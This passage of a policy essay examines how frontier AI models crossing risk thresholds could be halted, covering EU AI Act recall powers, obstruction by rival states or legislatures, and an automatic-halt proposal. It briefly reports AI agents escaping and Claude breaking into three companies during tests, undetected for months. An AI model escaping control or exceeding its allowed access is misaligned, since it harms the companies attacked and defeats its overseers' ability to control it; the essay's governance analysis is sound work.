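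Under the code, the company promises to stop developing, selling or using a model while it considers the risk unacceptable. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request safeguards, or request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to the European market, so the company could keep using the model in California. No US federal law lets the government stop the company for crossing the threshold.

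A rival state or a hostile legislature could interfere at every step.

| Step | What a rival state could do | What a hostile legislature could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell regulators | Classify its own developers' test results as secret | Override state reporting laws without replacing them |
| Assess the danger | Refuse to let outside evaluators in, or dispute their methods | Cut the regulator's budget or staff |
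| Order a halt | Keep its own developers working, so that stopping looks like losing | Postpone the power, or threaten tariffs against a foreign regulator |
| Warn the other great power | Treat the warning as a trick, or exploit the weakness it reveals | Forbid officials to share the information |

Some of this is already happening in milder forms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the planned investigations could raise tensions with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

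The procedure also depends on somebody noticing the problem. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's Claude happened in April, but the company found it only in the July review, and two of the three victims had not noticed, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). A five-day deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a break-in would not have shortened that three-month delay, though regular outside checks of test records might have.

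The parties could also reverse the default, as the Iran agreement did. Work on a model that crossed the threshold would stop at once and resume only when an independent evaluator cleared it. A company that took four months to answer questions would delay its own model. Under the present rules, it can usually carry on while the regulator waits. A rival would find it harder to block the halt by prolonging the discussion, though it could still refuse to join.

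An automatic halt would give companies a reason to set their thresholds too high or to avoid tests that might trigger it. Someone other than the companies would therefore have to set the thresholds and require the tests. False alarms would also cause needless halts, so the agreement would need a deadline for the evaluator as well as for the company.
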